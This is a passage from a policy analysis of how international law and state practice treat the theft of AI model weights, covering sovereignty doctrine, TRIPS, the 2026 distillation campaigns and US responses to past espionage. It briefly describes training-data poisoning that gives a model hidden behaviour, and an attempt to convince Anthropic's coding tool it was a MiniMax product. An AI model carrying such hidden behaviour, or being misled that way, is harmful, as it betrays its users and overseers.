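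The second of these objections is weaker now, at least for the United States. In a public speech in 2020, the Defense Department's general counsel said that the department reads international law as containing no ban on espionage itself, even when it intrudes to some extent on another country's territory. *Peacetime cyber espionage*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defense center in Tallinn, Estonia, quotes the speech. One government's opinion does not establish customary law, but it is the kind of claim that Buchan found missing.

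Most writers now ask instead whether a spy's methods break some other rule. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a restatement of the law by a group of experts, takes this approach. It has no legal force, though several governments have endorsed parts of it. Jensen (2018), one of the experts, summarizes their debates in a paper titled *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*. They agreed that cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law but that the method might. Most thought that copying data from abroad broke no rule, while a few thought that a theft could be severe enough to be illegal. Most also thought that a state violates another's sovereignty if its spy enters the country and plugs a USB drive into a government computer.

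On the majority's view, a Chinese officer who visits California and copies a model onto a drive probably violates American sovereignty, but one who copies it remotely from Shanghai probably does not. The 2015 commitment, by contrast, covers the remote theft but not the copying in California, because it applies only to theft by computer intrusion. If the thief is a recruited employee, China would be responsible only if the employee was working under its instructions or control, according to CCDCOE's *Scenario 09*, a worked example about spying on companies.

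In Lubin's own theory, whether spying is lawful depends on its purpose. States have a right to spy, but it is a weak one because the target has no duty to tolerate the spying and may catch and punish the spies. The right exists to protect national security and support international stability, and a state that spies for other reasons abuses it. Spying to help a company compete would therefore be unlawful as well as a broken promise. But the Tallinn experts found no ban on economic espionage in existing law. The accuser would also have to prove the purpose, because international courts do not presume that a state has abused its rights.

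Lubin adds that innovations developed by or for a military are always legitimate targets. That would cover a model a private company built for the Pentagon as well as one the government built itself, so nationalizing the company would not change its model's status.

### Whether copying a model violates sovereignty

Governments publicly disagree about whether an intrusion carried out from abroad can violate a state's sovereignty. CCDCOE and *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describe their positions, which the table applies to an intruder who copies a model's weights from abroad and leaves the originals intact. The last two columns are an interpretation, since no government seems to have published a position specifically on model theft.

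| Position on sovereignty | Examples | Does copying a company's model violate it? | Does copying a state's model violate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorized intrusion is a violation | France, the African Union | Yes | Yes |
| A violation requires damage, lost function or interference with governmental functions | Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, Japan | No | Probably not |
| Sovereignty is not a separate rule in cyberspace | Britain | No | No |
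| Remote intrusion is not a violation in itself, but may be in some circumstances | United States | Probably not | Probably not |

The answer does not clearly differ between the two owners in any row. Under the strictest position, the violation is complete once the intruder gets in. Buchan says explicitly that the test is whether the equipment is on the state's territory, regardless of who owns it. An American company's data center in Virginia would therefore have the same protection as the Pentagon's.

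Buchan's main authority is the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949. Britain had sent warships into Albanian waters to collect evidence of illegal minelaying, and the International Court of Justice held that this violated Albania's sovereignty. Buchan reads the judgment to mean that unauthorized entry violates sovereignty even if it causes no damage. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) extends similar reasoning to remote theft, because the intruder manipulates software on a server in the target state to copy the data. But the case does not settle whether theft by an intruder in Shanghai violates sovereignty, because it involved warships that were physically present in Albanian waters.

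On the other side, the American lawyers Gary Corn and Robert Taylor treat sovereignty as the basis for other rules, not a rule itself. According to *Respect for Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, they recognize only the bans on force and on coercive intervention. Jensen takes a middle position, that states adapt sovereignty to their practical needs. States let foreign satellites pass overhead but not foreign aircraft, and they have not generally treated espionage as a violation of sovereignty.

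### What state ownership adds

A government whose model was stolen could argue that the thief interfered with its "inherently governmental functions", meaning work that belongs to the state, such as holding elections or defending the country. State ownership of the model may not be enough to support this argument. Chatham House, the British think tank, considers companies' activities to be outside these functions even in states that control almost all of their economy. The government's claim would be weak if its nationalized laboratory mostly sold subscriptions, but stronger if the laboratory built models for the armed forces.

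Even a government that owned the model would probably fail to show a violation of sovereignty if the thief only copied the weights. CCDCOE finds no violation in two similar hypothetical cases, one involving a ministry and the other private firms. In *Scenario 02*, a foreign military unit takes more than 10 gigabytes of data from a foreign ministry. This does not impair the ministry's functions, because its services keep running and the intruders do not delete or change anything. In the other case, a military unit remotely takes hundreds of terabytes from high-technology firms.

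The answer might change if the intruder altered the model. Kurosaki discusses poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts training data so that a model learns hidden behavior. Researchers showed that for $60 an attacker could have poisoned parts of the datasets used to train major models. A government could argue that a poisoned model has lost some of its function, but it might be unable to prove this until the hidden behavior appeared, perhaps years later. If the model did government work by then, that would support a claim of interference with governmental functions. A company's model on a government network could support the same claim.

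A second possible argument is that the thief intervened in the victim's affairs. International law forbids one state to coerce another over matters that the other is free to decide for itself. By the usual reading, copying information is not coercion, because a government that loses its model can still make the same decisions as before. Buchan concedes that scholars almost all agree on this reading, but argues that it protects states too little. He would count any serious act that undermines a state's authority as coercive, including the theft of information that the state created. Seriousness would depend on the scale of the spying and the kind of information. Stealing the secret model of a national program would probably qualify, but it would be harder to argue that stealing a company's model undermines the state's authority. This is one of the few places where nationalization would clearly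 strengthen the legal case against spying, but only under Buchan's minority view.

State ownership could also strengthen the owner's legal complaint if the weights were on servers abroad. Suppose the US government kept a copy of its model in a Norwegian data center and a third country stole it from there. Norway could complain about the intrusion into its territory, but the United States would need another basis and might appeal to the immunity of state property. A 2004 UN convention protects a state and its property from the jurisdiction of foreign courts, with an exception for commercial transactions. Buchan and the German scholar Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg infer a broader principle, that a state's non-commercial property is part of its sovereignty wherever it is.

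This principle is hard to apply to a model for two reasons. First, the convention restrains courts, and deriving a rule against foreign spies from it would be a large extension. Second, the principle covers only property that a state uses exclusively for non-commercial purposes, so a state laboratory with paying customers might be unable to claim immunity. Von Heinegg's wording includes objects that a state uses but does not own, so a private company's model might qualify if it ran solely for the NSA.

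International law clearly protects one kind of government information from spies, the archives of embassies and consulates. These archives, including official email, are inviolable wherever they are. In CCDCOE's foreign-ministry case, stealing consular correspondence was unlawful even though copying it did not impair governmental functions. States could agree to protect model weights in a similar way, but they have not.

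### Why AI may change what governments want from the law

Kurosaki, a Japanese professor of international law, describes the disagreement over sovereignty as a trade-off. A strict rule protects a state's networks from foreign intruders but restricts its own spies. The United States and Britain have preferred to leave their spies free. They now regard AI as a strategic asset, but their position leaves them without a clear legal complaint when someone steals it.

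Stealing model weights is more serious than the 2015 theft of US government personnel records, partly because the owner cannot recall stolen weights. US policy has already treated weights as vital. In January 2025 the Biden administration created the first export controls on advanced model weights, although the Trump administration rescinded them that May. Under Pax Silica, a State Department initiative, 24 signatories have promised to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". Kurosaki thinks such policies imply that stealing weights is wrongful, though the United States has avoided saying so in legal terms.

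The United States mainly gives up the right to take countermeasures. These are normally unlawful acts, such as suspending a treaty obligation, that a state may use to make another state stop breaking the law. If the theft was lawful, the victim may respond only in ways that are lawful anyway, such as sanctions and expulsions. Allies could impose sanctions too, but each would act under its own laws, without a shared finding that the thief had violated international law.

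Kurosaki expects customary law to move toward the strict position. The African Union, which speaks for 55 states, calls any unauthorized access by a state to computer systems on another's territory unlawful. Austria's 2024 position paper applies this view to industrial espionage. Kurosaki argues that Chinese and Russian hacking does not refute the rule, because states weaken a rule only when they claim the conduct is lawful, not when they deny breaking it. But by that reasoning, the Defense Department's 2020 statement is significant evidence against the strict rule, because in it the government with the most to lose from model theft claims that such conduct is lawful.

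AI also increases the value of the freedom a strict rule would take away. If the NSA is using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks, as press reports say, better models are making its intrusions more productive while giving it more to protect. American officials could reasonably decide to keep their freedom and rely on sanctions and better security. Kurosaki says they can no longer put off the choice, but does not tell them to choose otherwise.

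None of this requires nationalization, since the export controls covered private companies' weights and a strict rule would protect private data centers. But a government that owned the leading laboratories would itself bear the loss from a theft, which might make its lawyers more willing to consider the French position.

### What private ownership adds

A company can claim a trade secret in the ordinary commercial sense, which a ministry usually cannot. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, has required WTO members to protect trade secrets since 1995. Under Article 39, people and companies must be able to prevent others from acquiring their secret information "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". The information must meet much the same conditions as under the Economic Espionage Act, so a company's frontier model would probably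 qualify.

The argument from TRIPS is that a government required to protect foreigners' trade secrets can hardly be free to steal them. This fits the language of Joel Brenner, the former head of US counterintelligence, who calls Chinese intelligence services' theft of intellectual property "larceny", a crime against property, in a passage that Rascoff quotes. *Adjudicating Cyber Espionage Cases Through the World Trade Organization's Dispute Settlement System* argues that the agreement's protection can extend to state hacking. Malawer (2015), in *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage*, also looks to TRIPS for a remedy, but admits that lawyers would have to interpret it creatively.

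The main objection is that TRIPS obliges China to give American companies legal protection in China, such as a court that will hear their complaint, but does not clearly oblige it to refrain from stealing from a server in California. A spy agency could also argue that it does not engage in commercial practices, although this would be less convincing if it gave the model to a Chinese company. CCDCOE reports that there is no international consensus that TRIPS covers spying by a foreign state. The case might be stronger if a Chinese company sold the stolen model in China and Chinese courts refused to stop it, because China would then have failed to protect the secret on its own territory.

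Nationalization would not necessarily end this claim. Only governments can bring WTO cases, so the United States would be the complainant either way. A state-owned corporation that sold its models could still have trade secrets with commercial value. If the owner were an agency with no customers, the United States would find it harder to show that Article 39 protects that kind of owner and that the agency's loss is a matter of trade.

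A private company might try to sue a foreign state directly for stealing its model. States are normally immune from such suits, but usually not for their commercial activities. A report by the law firm Mannheimer Swartling, quoted by CCDCOE, argues that stealing intellectual property is comparable to commercial activity and should not be immune. CCDCOE considers it unclear whether a company could succeed in a domestic court or under an investment treaty. The suit would be harder to win if the model belonged to a government program, because the foreign state could more easily present the theft as an act of state against a rival.

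### *Timor-Leste v. Australia*

The International Court of Justice has come closest to these questions in a case about oil and gas. Lubin recounts the background. In 2004 Timor-Leste, one of Asia's poorest countries, was negotiating with Australia over gas under the sea between them. Four Australian intelligence officers posed as aid workers renovating Timor-Leste's government offices and bugged the rooms of the prime minister and the cabinet. Timor-Leste later challenged the resulting treaty in arbitration. In 2013 Australian agents entered the Australian office of a lawyer advising Timor-Leste and seized documents and data about the dispute.

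Timor-Leste asked the Court to declare that the seizure had violated its sovereignty and to order Australia to return the papers and destroy all copies. On March 3, 2014, the Court issued an interim order requiring Australia to keep the material sealed, prevent anyone from using it to Timor-Leste's disadvantage, and stop interfering in Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers. The Court did not order Australia to return the papers.

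At that stage Timor-Leste had to show only that the rights it claimed were plausible. The Court found it plausible that a state has a right to communicate confidentially with its lawyers about arbitration and negotiations, and said this right might follow from the sovereign equality of states. It did not decide whether the right existed or whether Australia had violated it. It also did not rule on the bugging, which was a matter for the arbitration. The two governments later settled, so the Court never issued a final judgment.

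Australia had taken the papers on its own soil, so it had not intruded on Timor-Leste's territory, yet the Court thought Timor-Leste might have a sovereign right in them. Buchan infers from the order that a state's information can keep its sovereign protection abroad, which would support a US claim over its model in Norway. Lubin reads the order more narrowly, as recognizing something like lawyer-client confidentiality. Lubin's reading seems better, because the Court's reasoning was about fairness between two states in a legal dispute. Model weights have nothing to do with legal advice, and copying them gives a thief no advantage in court.

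Still, being a state gave Timor-Leste its best legal argument. If the same papers had been taken from a private oil company's lawyer, the company could not have brought a case in the Court or relied on the equality of states. But being a state also made Timor-Leste a more conventional target for espionage. The original target was a government in the middle of trade negotiations, and the American version of the rule against commercial espionage allows spying on such governments.

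### When the legal and political complaints conflict

A nationalized AI laboratory's legal arguments against espionage could conflict, and their strength would depend on its customers. If the laboratory sold models to the public, the government could more credibly accuse a thief of commercial espionage, and could perhaps bring a TRIPS claim. But those sales would weaken any argument based on immunity or governmental functions. If the laboratory worked only for the armed forces, those two arguments would be stronger, but other governments could more easily regard the theft as ordinary military espionage.

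Nationalization would bring only small legal gains that depend on contested readings of international law, and the United States has reason not to use them. To argue that China broke international law by remotely copying a government model, American lawyers would have to depart from the Defense Department's 2020 position. If they adopted France's position instead, China could use it against the NSA's reported intrusion into Huawei's servers.

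An ally that already holds the strict view would be freer to object. France could call the theft unlawful whether the model belonged to Anthropic or to the Pentagon, even if its officials privately considered a government program a legitimate target. The United States might therefore still get allied support after nationalization, but France would be condemning the theft under a rule that the United States itself does not accept.

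## Whether the rule against commercial espionage has reduced theft

A government that nationalized its AI laboratories might find it harder to invoke the rule against commercial espionage after a theft. How much protection it would lose depends on whether the rule prevents theft. If China ignores the rule, a private laboratory is no safer than a state-owned one, although American diplomats could still cite a theft from the private one as a broken promise.

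The best public evidence is a count of Chinese intrusions from 2013 to 2016. Intrusions fell steeply, but the decline began more than a year before Obama and Xi promised in September 2015 that their governments would not conduct cyber theft for commercial advantage.

### FireEye's count of intrusions

FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 72 groups of hackers that the security company suspected of working from China or otherwise serving Chinese state interests. FireEye counted 262 network compromises going back to early 2013, defining a compromise as a successful remote entry into a victim's network. Of these, 182 were against American organizations and 80 were against organizations in 25 other countries. One victim was a private Chinese conglomerate.

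The data came from break-ins FireEye investigated and networks it monitored, so they depended on who its customers were. FireEye thought the data still gave a reasonable picture of Chinese activity.

The monthly number of compromises began to fall in mid-2014. FireEye published the monthly numbers only as a chart, so the figures people read from it differ slightly. Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* gives 60 in February 2013 and fewer than 10 by May 2016. Goldsmith's *U.S. Attribution of China’s Cyber-Theft Aids Xi’s Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts* (2016) gives 60 to 70 a month in 2014 and fewer than 10 from the fall of 2015. SC Media's *China cyber incursions drop, but more focused, report* puts the final figure below five. Reuters reported a fall of 90 percent in two years.

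The chart is labeled "active" compromises, so its monthly figures presumably count a long intrusion again in every month it lasted. They cannot all be new break-ins, because 60 a month would have reached FireEye's total of 262 in less than five months. The fall could mean that hackers broke in less often, that victims removed them sooner, or both. FireEye's customers were paying it to find intruders, and they may well have got better at finding them.

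A more serious problem is that FireEye counted every kind of intrusion, against governments as well as companies, whether or not the hackers took anything. We therefore can't tell from its count whether commercial theft almost stopped during these years or fell no faster than other intrusions.

Commercial espionage did not stop altogether, judging by the intrusions FireEye still saw. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. Three of the groups broke into four firms that make semiconductors or the chemicals used to make them, though FireEye did not see them steal any data. At an American high-tech company, hackers gathered files about navigation software, probably to steal them. Another group used the same tools to keep breaking into chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016.

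A FireEye spokesperson told SC Media that the groups seemed especially interested in technology with both military and civilian uses, and in know-how that would help the Chinese economy "move up the value chain". Only theft of the second kind would clearly break the 2015 commitment, and only if the Chinese government was behind it. FireEye wrote that navigation technology could serve military and economic ends equally well, and that nobody could classify such a theft without seeing what the thief did with the data. It also doubted that the government directed all 72 groups, which probably included contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals.

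### Why the intrusions fell

The 2015 commitment cannot have started a decline that began in mid-2014. FireEye noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2015, and suggested that someone might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity during the meeting. The commitment may have helped keep the numbers low afterwards. Security executives and government advisers told Reuters in June 2016 that China appeared to be keeping its word. Segal describes two rounds of talks between the two countries' security ministries and a hotline that was running by August 2016. But Xi may have promised to stop something he had already decided to cut back.

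The American indictments fit the timing better, since the Justice Department charged five Chinese officers in May 2014, about when the decline began. In late 2015, US officials said that the Chinese military had scaled back its economic hacking after the charges, according to a press report that the blog China Watch Canada (2016) reposted. One group in FireEye's study seems to have stopped targeting American victims after 2014 and turned to Taiwan, India and Japan, though it still used hacked servers in the United States as a base. Fear of American prosecution might explain that change. Obama created the power to impose sanctions only in April 2015, too late to explain the start of the decline, but the threat of sanctions may explain why Xi agreed to the promise.

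It is less obvious why the charges would have had such a large effect. The officers were unlikely ever to be tried in the United States, and Goldsmith judged that the penalties the country had imposed or threatened were not heavy.

Xi also had his own reasons to rein in the hackers. In January 2013 he announced a campaign against corruption, partly to stop officials and soldiers from using state resources for themselves. In February 2014 he took charge of a new central body for Internet security. Stewart Baker guessed that Chinese generals were selling stolen secrets to the highest bidder. If he was right, their hacking units would have been an obvious target for the campaign. Xi's reorganization of the military's cyber forces is a weaker explanation, because it came on the last day of 2015, after most of the decline. FireEye also saw no coordinated change in how the groups behaved, which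 is a little surprising if a central command was imposing discipline on them.

Goldsmith had been skeptical of the 2015 agreement, and wrote about FireEye's findings partly to acknowledge that intrusions had fallen. He attributes the fall to both the indictments and Xi's campaign, and argues that the United States helped Xi by exposing what Chinese units were doing. He cites John Carlin, then the Justice Department's head of national security, who had suggested that some Chinese officials didn't know what others in their government were doing until the United States made it public. If so, the charges worked mostly by informing the Chinese government, which would explain how a mild punishment could have a large effect.

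This seems the most convincing of the four explanations, but it is not encouraging for an AI laboratory. If Xi wanted to stop officers from stealing for their own profit, he did not have to accept that stealing from companies was wrong, and he could still order the theft of a frontier model.

The remaining possibility is that the hackers learned to hide. Segal warned at the time that "absence of evidence is not the same thing as evidence of absence". FireEye describes a group that had one of its favorite tools exposed by a report in late 2014 and then developed replacements, some designed to avoid detection. Recorded Future (2023), a threat-intelligence company, later described a broad Chinese move toward stealth. Hackers routed their traffic through large anonymizing networks and used software already on the victim's computers ("living off the land") instead of malware that a scanner might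 recognize.

The number of intrusions FireEye saw is the true number multiplied by its chance of noticing each one. Better hiding could therefore explain the whole 90 percent decline only if that chance had also fallen by 90 percent. The table shows what the decline would imply about the true number of intrusions if the chance had changed.

| FireEye's chance of noticing an intrusion | Fall in the true number of intrusions |
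|---|---|
| Stayed the same | 90 percent |
| Fell by half | 80 percent |
| Fell by three-quarters | 60 percent |
| Fell by nine-tenths | None |

FireEye specialized in tracking these groups and is unlikely to have become ten times worse at finding them in two years, so most of the fall was probably real, at least among the kinds of organization that hired FireEye. Some of the hacking may have moved elsewhere. Segal cites the Russian security company Kaspersky, which reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defense, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

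### The record after 2016

By 2018 the US government was saying that China had broken its promise. In March the Office of the US Trade Representative concluded that the Chinese government had conducted and supported intrusions into American companies' networks to obtain trade secrets. In November it reported that the intrusions were continuing. The office was not a neutral judge, because its findings were also the legal basis for new tariffs on Chinese goods.

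In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with hacking in association with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. According to the indictment, their group stole from more than 45 technology companies and also copied personal data on more than 100,000 members of the US Navy. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said the hacking violated the 2015 commitment. The charges covered roughly 2006 to 2018, so some of the alleged theft happened before the commitment was made.

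These accusations are compatible with FireEye's figures. The United States charged soldiers with hacking in 2014, but the hackers it charged in 2018 allegedly worked with the civilian service. Xi may have curbed the army's conspicuous and partly freelance hacking while the more careful civilian service kept stealing from companies. In that case, theft fell but the government never gave it up. Neither the trade findings nor the indictment included a count comparable to FireEye's, so it is impossible to say how much of the earlier decline lasted.

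More recent American warnings mostly concern other kinds of hacking. In August 2025 the NSA (2025) and its partners described hackers sponsored by the Chinese government in the networks of telecommunications, transport and lodging companies, and in government and military networks. A year later the NSA (2026) joined a warning about a Chinese-linked group, QTFY, that was targeting the military and critical infrastructure. Phone and hotel records help a spy agency follow people, and access to infrastructure could be useful in a war, so these look like national security operations carried out through private companies. Neither warning was an assessment of the 2015 commitment, and both would look much the same whether China was stealing very little for its companies or a great deal.

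### The summits of 2026

The United States made public accusations about AI shortly before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, and again shortly before they met in Washington in September. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the April accusation could complicate Trump's trip.

The results that the governments and the press emphasized included no new promise about theft. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit describes "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", and The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump’s China visit highlights trade deals* summarizes its agreements as concerning trade, investment and regional security. In September the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), which reported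 no major breakthroughs. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) says the summit launched a dialogue on AI but left competition over technology unresolved.

It is unclear whether the presidents discussed model theft in private. The 2015 commitment has no expiry date, so they did not need to renew it to keep it formally in effect. But Obama made commercial hacking a central issue of the 2015 summit. If Trump did the same for model theft in 2026, no comparable announcement resulted.

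### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Before the summits, Chinese companies were accused of distilling American models on a very large scale. These campaigns only partly test the rule, but their commercial purpose is much clearer than in most espionage cases.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the first detailed account of the year, accused three Chinese laboratories of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers, which made the distillation harder to spot.

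The requests were more systematic than ordinary use. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which gave it examples for teaching its own model to reason. It also used Claude as the judge in its training process by having it grade answers against a set of criteria. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

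Anthropic traced the campaigns to the three laboratories with high confidence, and in DeepSeek's case to particular researchers, but it did not say that the Chinese government had ordered them. The White House science office was also careful in its April memo, blaming "foreign entities, principally based in China", as Asia Times quotes it. That wording gives the culprits' location but does not identify whom they work for. Axios paraphrased this as "China-backed actors", which is a stronger claim.

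The US government went a little further on September 8, when a joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had originally named, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The companies had allegedly extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, since late 2024. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), Moonshot allegedly used Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and MiniMax tried to convince Anthropic's coding tool that it was a MiniMax product. The agencies also called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training its V3 model misleading because it left out the cost of the data that DeepSeek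 had taken.

In a passage that CyberScoop quotes, the agencies wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. But Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which was written after the April memo and favored a tough response, conceded that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any one laboratory. Chinese laboratories do have a reason to rely on distillation, which Kyle Chan told a House committee in April helps them improve their models despite a shortage of computing power.

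On the Chinese government's role, the agencies said only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", as quoted in the Associated Press article *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). SecureWorld points out that this is an inference and that the advisory gives no direct evidence of state direction.

In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models, and their chairmen wrote that Beijing was "using stolen intelligence to close the gap". The committees themselves investigated how American companies use Chinese models, but the chairmen cited federal investigations for the claim about proxy networks and fraudulent accounts, so their report adds less independent support for that claim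 than its tone suggests. They also described state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing that help the leading Chinese developers survive heavy losses.

China denies wrongdoing. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, urged the United States not to smear China and credited the country's progress to self-reliance, according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the Commerce Ministry argued that distillation is a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones, and that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against the Chinese companies.

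The ministry has a point about the technique, and Anthropic itself calls distillation widely used and legitimate. But Anthropic complained about fake accounts and broken terms of service. The ministry's longer statement, in Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026), partly answers this by calling American companies' terms abusive because they exclude users by region. It also accuses Washington of using its security agencies to interfere in normal commerce and of tying the interests of a few companies to national security. These accusations would make much less sense if the US government owned the companies.

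### Why distillation is only a partial test

Even if every American allegation is true, China may not have broken the 2015 commitment. A government that knows what its companies are doing and lets them continue has not clearly supported them. The subsidies that the House committees describe strengthen the case that China did support them, but funding AI development in general is different from funding distillation. The G20 version of the commitment also may not cover a government that only tolerates what its companies do.

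It is also debatable whether distillation is theft. A hacker who copies weights takes a file that the laboratory never meant to release, while a distiller queries a service that the laboratory sells, often paying for the answers, and lies about who is asking. The hacker also gets the full model, whereas distilled models, as the science office acknowledged in its memo, "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

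The campaigns show that the rule has not made Chinese companies reluctant to copy American models, and that the Chinese government has not stopped them. They are much weaker evidence about whether a Chinese intelligence service would steal weights.

The distillation campaigns are indirect evidence that Chinese spies are not routinely stealing the best American models and handing them to companies. If they were, the companies would probably not need to distill so much. A company that had Claude's weights would have little reason to put 13 million questions to it through fake accounts, and MiniMax's quick switch to Anthropic's new model suggests that it had no better source.

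This is weak evidence of restraint, though. The spies may have tried and failed. They may have succeeded and kept the weights for themselves, since a company that released a stolen model would risk exposing the operation. Or distillation may be so easy and deniable that nobody has tried to steal the weights. In none of these cases would the rule have protected the American laboratories.

### How much protection nationalization could cost

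The public record suggests that the rule has had a modest effect. Chinese hacking of American organizations fell between 2014 and 2016, and China's 2015 promise may have helped to keep it down for a year or two. American pressure and Xi's wish to control his own hackers probably did more. By 2018 the United States considered the promise broken, and no figures published since then show whether China still steals less for its companies than it did in 2013.

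The rule would also be harder to maintain for frontier AI than for steel or solar panels. The Chinese state lost relatively little by giving up the theft of secrets from companies in those industries, especially if corrupt units were keeping part of the profit. A frontier model could be worth far more, and the country's leaders might well make the decision to steal one.

The most successful thefts are the least likely to be detected, which is the largest gap in the evidence. If an intelligence service copied a model's weights, ran them on its own computers and told no company, the laboratory might never find out. It would be just as hard to observe an official in Beijing deciding not to steal a model because of the 2015 commitment. Such decisions may have happened, but a government considering whether to nationalize its laboratories would be unwise to count on them. The rule probably does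 little to deter a determined state, so nationalization would probably remove little protection.

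## How governments have answered thefts from agencies and from companies

A state deciding whether to steal a model will probably care less about the wording of the 2015 commitment than about what happened to earlier thieves. The best-known cases do not show the United States responding more mildly to thefts from its own agencies than to thefts from companies, a difference we would expect if government ownership made theft more acceptable. Presidents imposed sanctions after some thefts of each kind but not others, and whether anyone went to prison depended mostly on whether the police could arrest them.

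The table gives the public American response in eight cases. It leaves out secret retaliation, because a government that hacked the thief in return would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

| Theft | Victim | Did Washington blame a state? | Criminal charges | Sanctions | Expulsions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic secrets, 1940s | Government | Yes | Spies and couriers | None known for the spying itself | None known |
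| Personnel records, 2015 | Government | Only as "leading suspect" | None for the breach itself | No | No |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Agencies and companies | Yes | None known | Yes | Ten officials |
| US Treasury, 2024 | Government | Yes | The hacker, over a wider campaign | Yes | No |
| Steel, solar and nuclear secrets, charged in 2014 | Companies | Yes | Five officers | Threatened in 2015, not imposed | No |
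| Telecommunications networks, 2024 | Companies | Yes | None known | Yes | No |
| Google's AI secrets, 2022–23 | Company | Yes, but a judge found the proof insufficient | One engineer | Five Chinese entities | No |
| Distillation, 2024–26 | Companies | Said China was likely aware | None known | Threatened | No |

### The atomic spies

Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall both gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, but only Fuchs was charged. Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, confessed in 1950. A British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison, the maximum for passing secrets to a country that was an ally when he spied for it, and he served nine. American investigators identified Hall from decoded Soviet cables, but he admitted nothing, and prosecutors could not use the cables without revealing that the United States had broken the code.

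The United States executed the Rosenbergs, although they had probably given Moscow less useful information than either physicist. Harry Gold, who carried Fuchs's papers, got 30 years. These sentences depended on confessions, usable evidence and the politics of the Korean War at least as much as on the damage the spies had done.

The Soviet Union itself suffered no penalty that is easy to identify. Anatoli Yakovlev, the consular official in New York who managed Gold, had gone home in 1946, so American prosecutors could only indict him in his absence. When the arrests began in 1950, the United States was already restricting exports to the Soviet bloc and had formed a military alliance against it, so it had few ordinary penalties left. Britain arguably suffered more than the Soviet Union did, because Fuchs's arrest helped to end talks on restoring nuclear cooperation with the United States.

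This is a discouraging precedent for a nationalized laboratory. The spies stole from the government's most secret program, and the government severely punished those it could reach, but the state that had recruited them kept the bomb design and faced few visible consequences.

### From the personnel records to SolarWinds

The restrained US response to the 2015 theft of federal personnel records is the best evidence that ownership matters. Intelligence chiefs came close to congratulating the hackers. The Obama administration did not formally accuse China at the time, imposed no sanctions over the breach and expelled nobody. The press reported that summer that the administration had decided to retaliate in some way, but it never announced having done so. In December, Chinese state media reported that China had arrested the hackers, whom they described as ordinary criminals. In 2017 the FBI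 arrested a Chinese man over rare malware that investigators had linked to the breach, but the charges concerned intrusions at companies.

There was also a legal reason for restraint. The sanctions order that Obama had signed in April 2015 covered the theft of trade secrets and personal data only if it was for commercial advantage or private financial gain. Officials who thought China wanted the records for intelligence work therefore had no obvious power to impose sanctions. Obama could have signed a broader order but chose not to. The order he signed depended on why the data was taken, not who held it, so it would have been just as hard to use against a spy agency that took the same kind of records from a private insurer.

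The United States responded much more harshly to the SolarWinds intrusions. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, hid malicious code in updates to network software sold by the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the hackers then broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. On April 15, 2021, the Biden administration blamed the SVR by name, expelled ten Russian officials, sanctioned six Russian technology companies and restricted American banks' purchases of new Russian government debt. Russia expelled ten Americans in return.

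By Hayden's test, this was also honorable espionage, since a spy agency was reading other governments' files. The White House justified its response mainly by the intruders' method, which put thousands of networks at risk to spy on a few and left private companies to pay for much of the cleanup. The same reasoning would apply to the theft of a model if the thief broke into widely used software to reach it, whoever owned the laboratory.

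Biden announced the penalties together with others for Russian interference in the 2020 election and Russia's conduct in Crimea, so we cannot tell how much of the package was for SolarWinds. The case still counts against the prediction that allies will not support the United States when someone spies on its agencies. Britain joined in blaming the SVR, NATO and the European Union declared their solidarity, and Poland expelled three Russian diplomats. But so many of the victims were companies that the allies did not have to decide whether to do this for the nine agencies alone.

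### Two breaches punished on the same day

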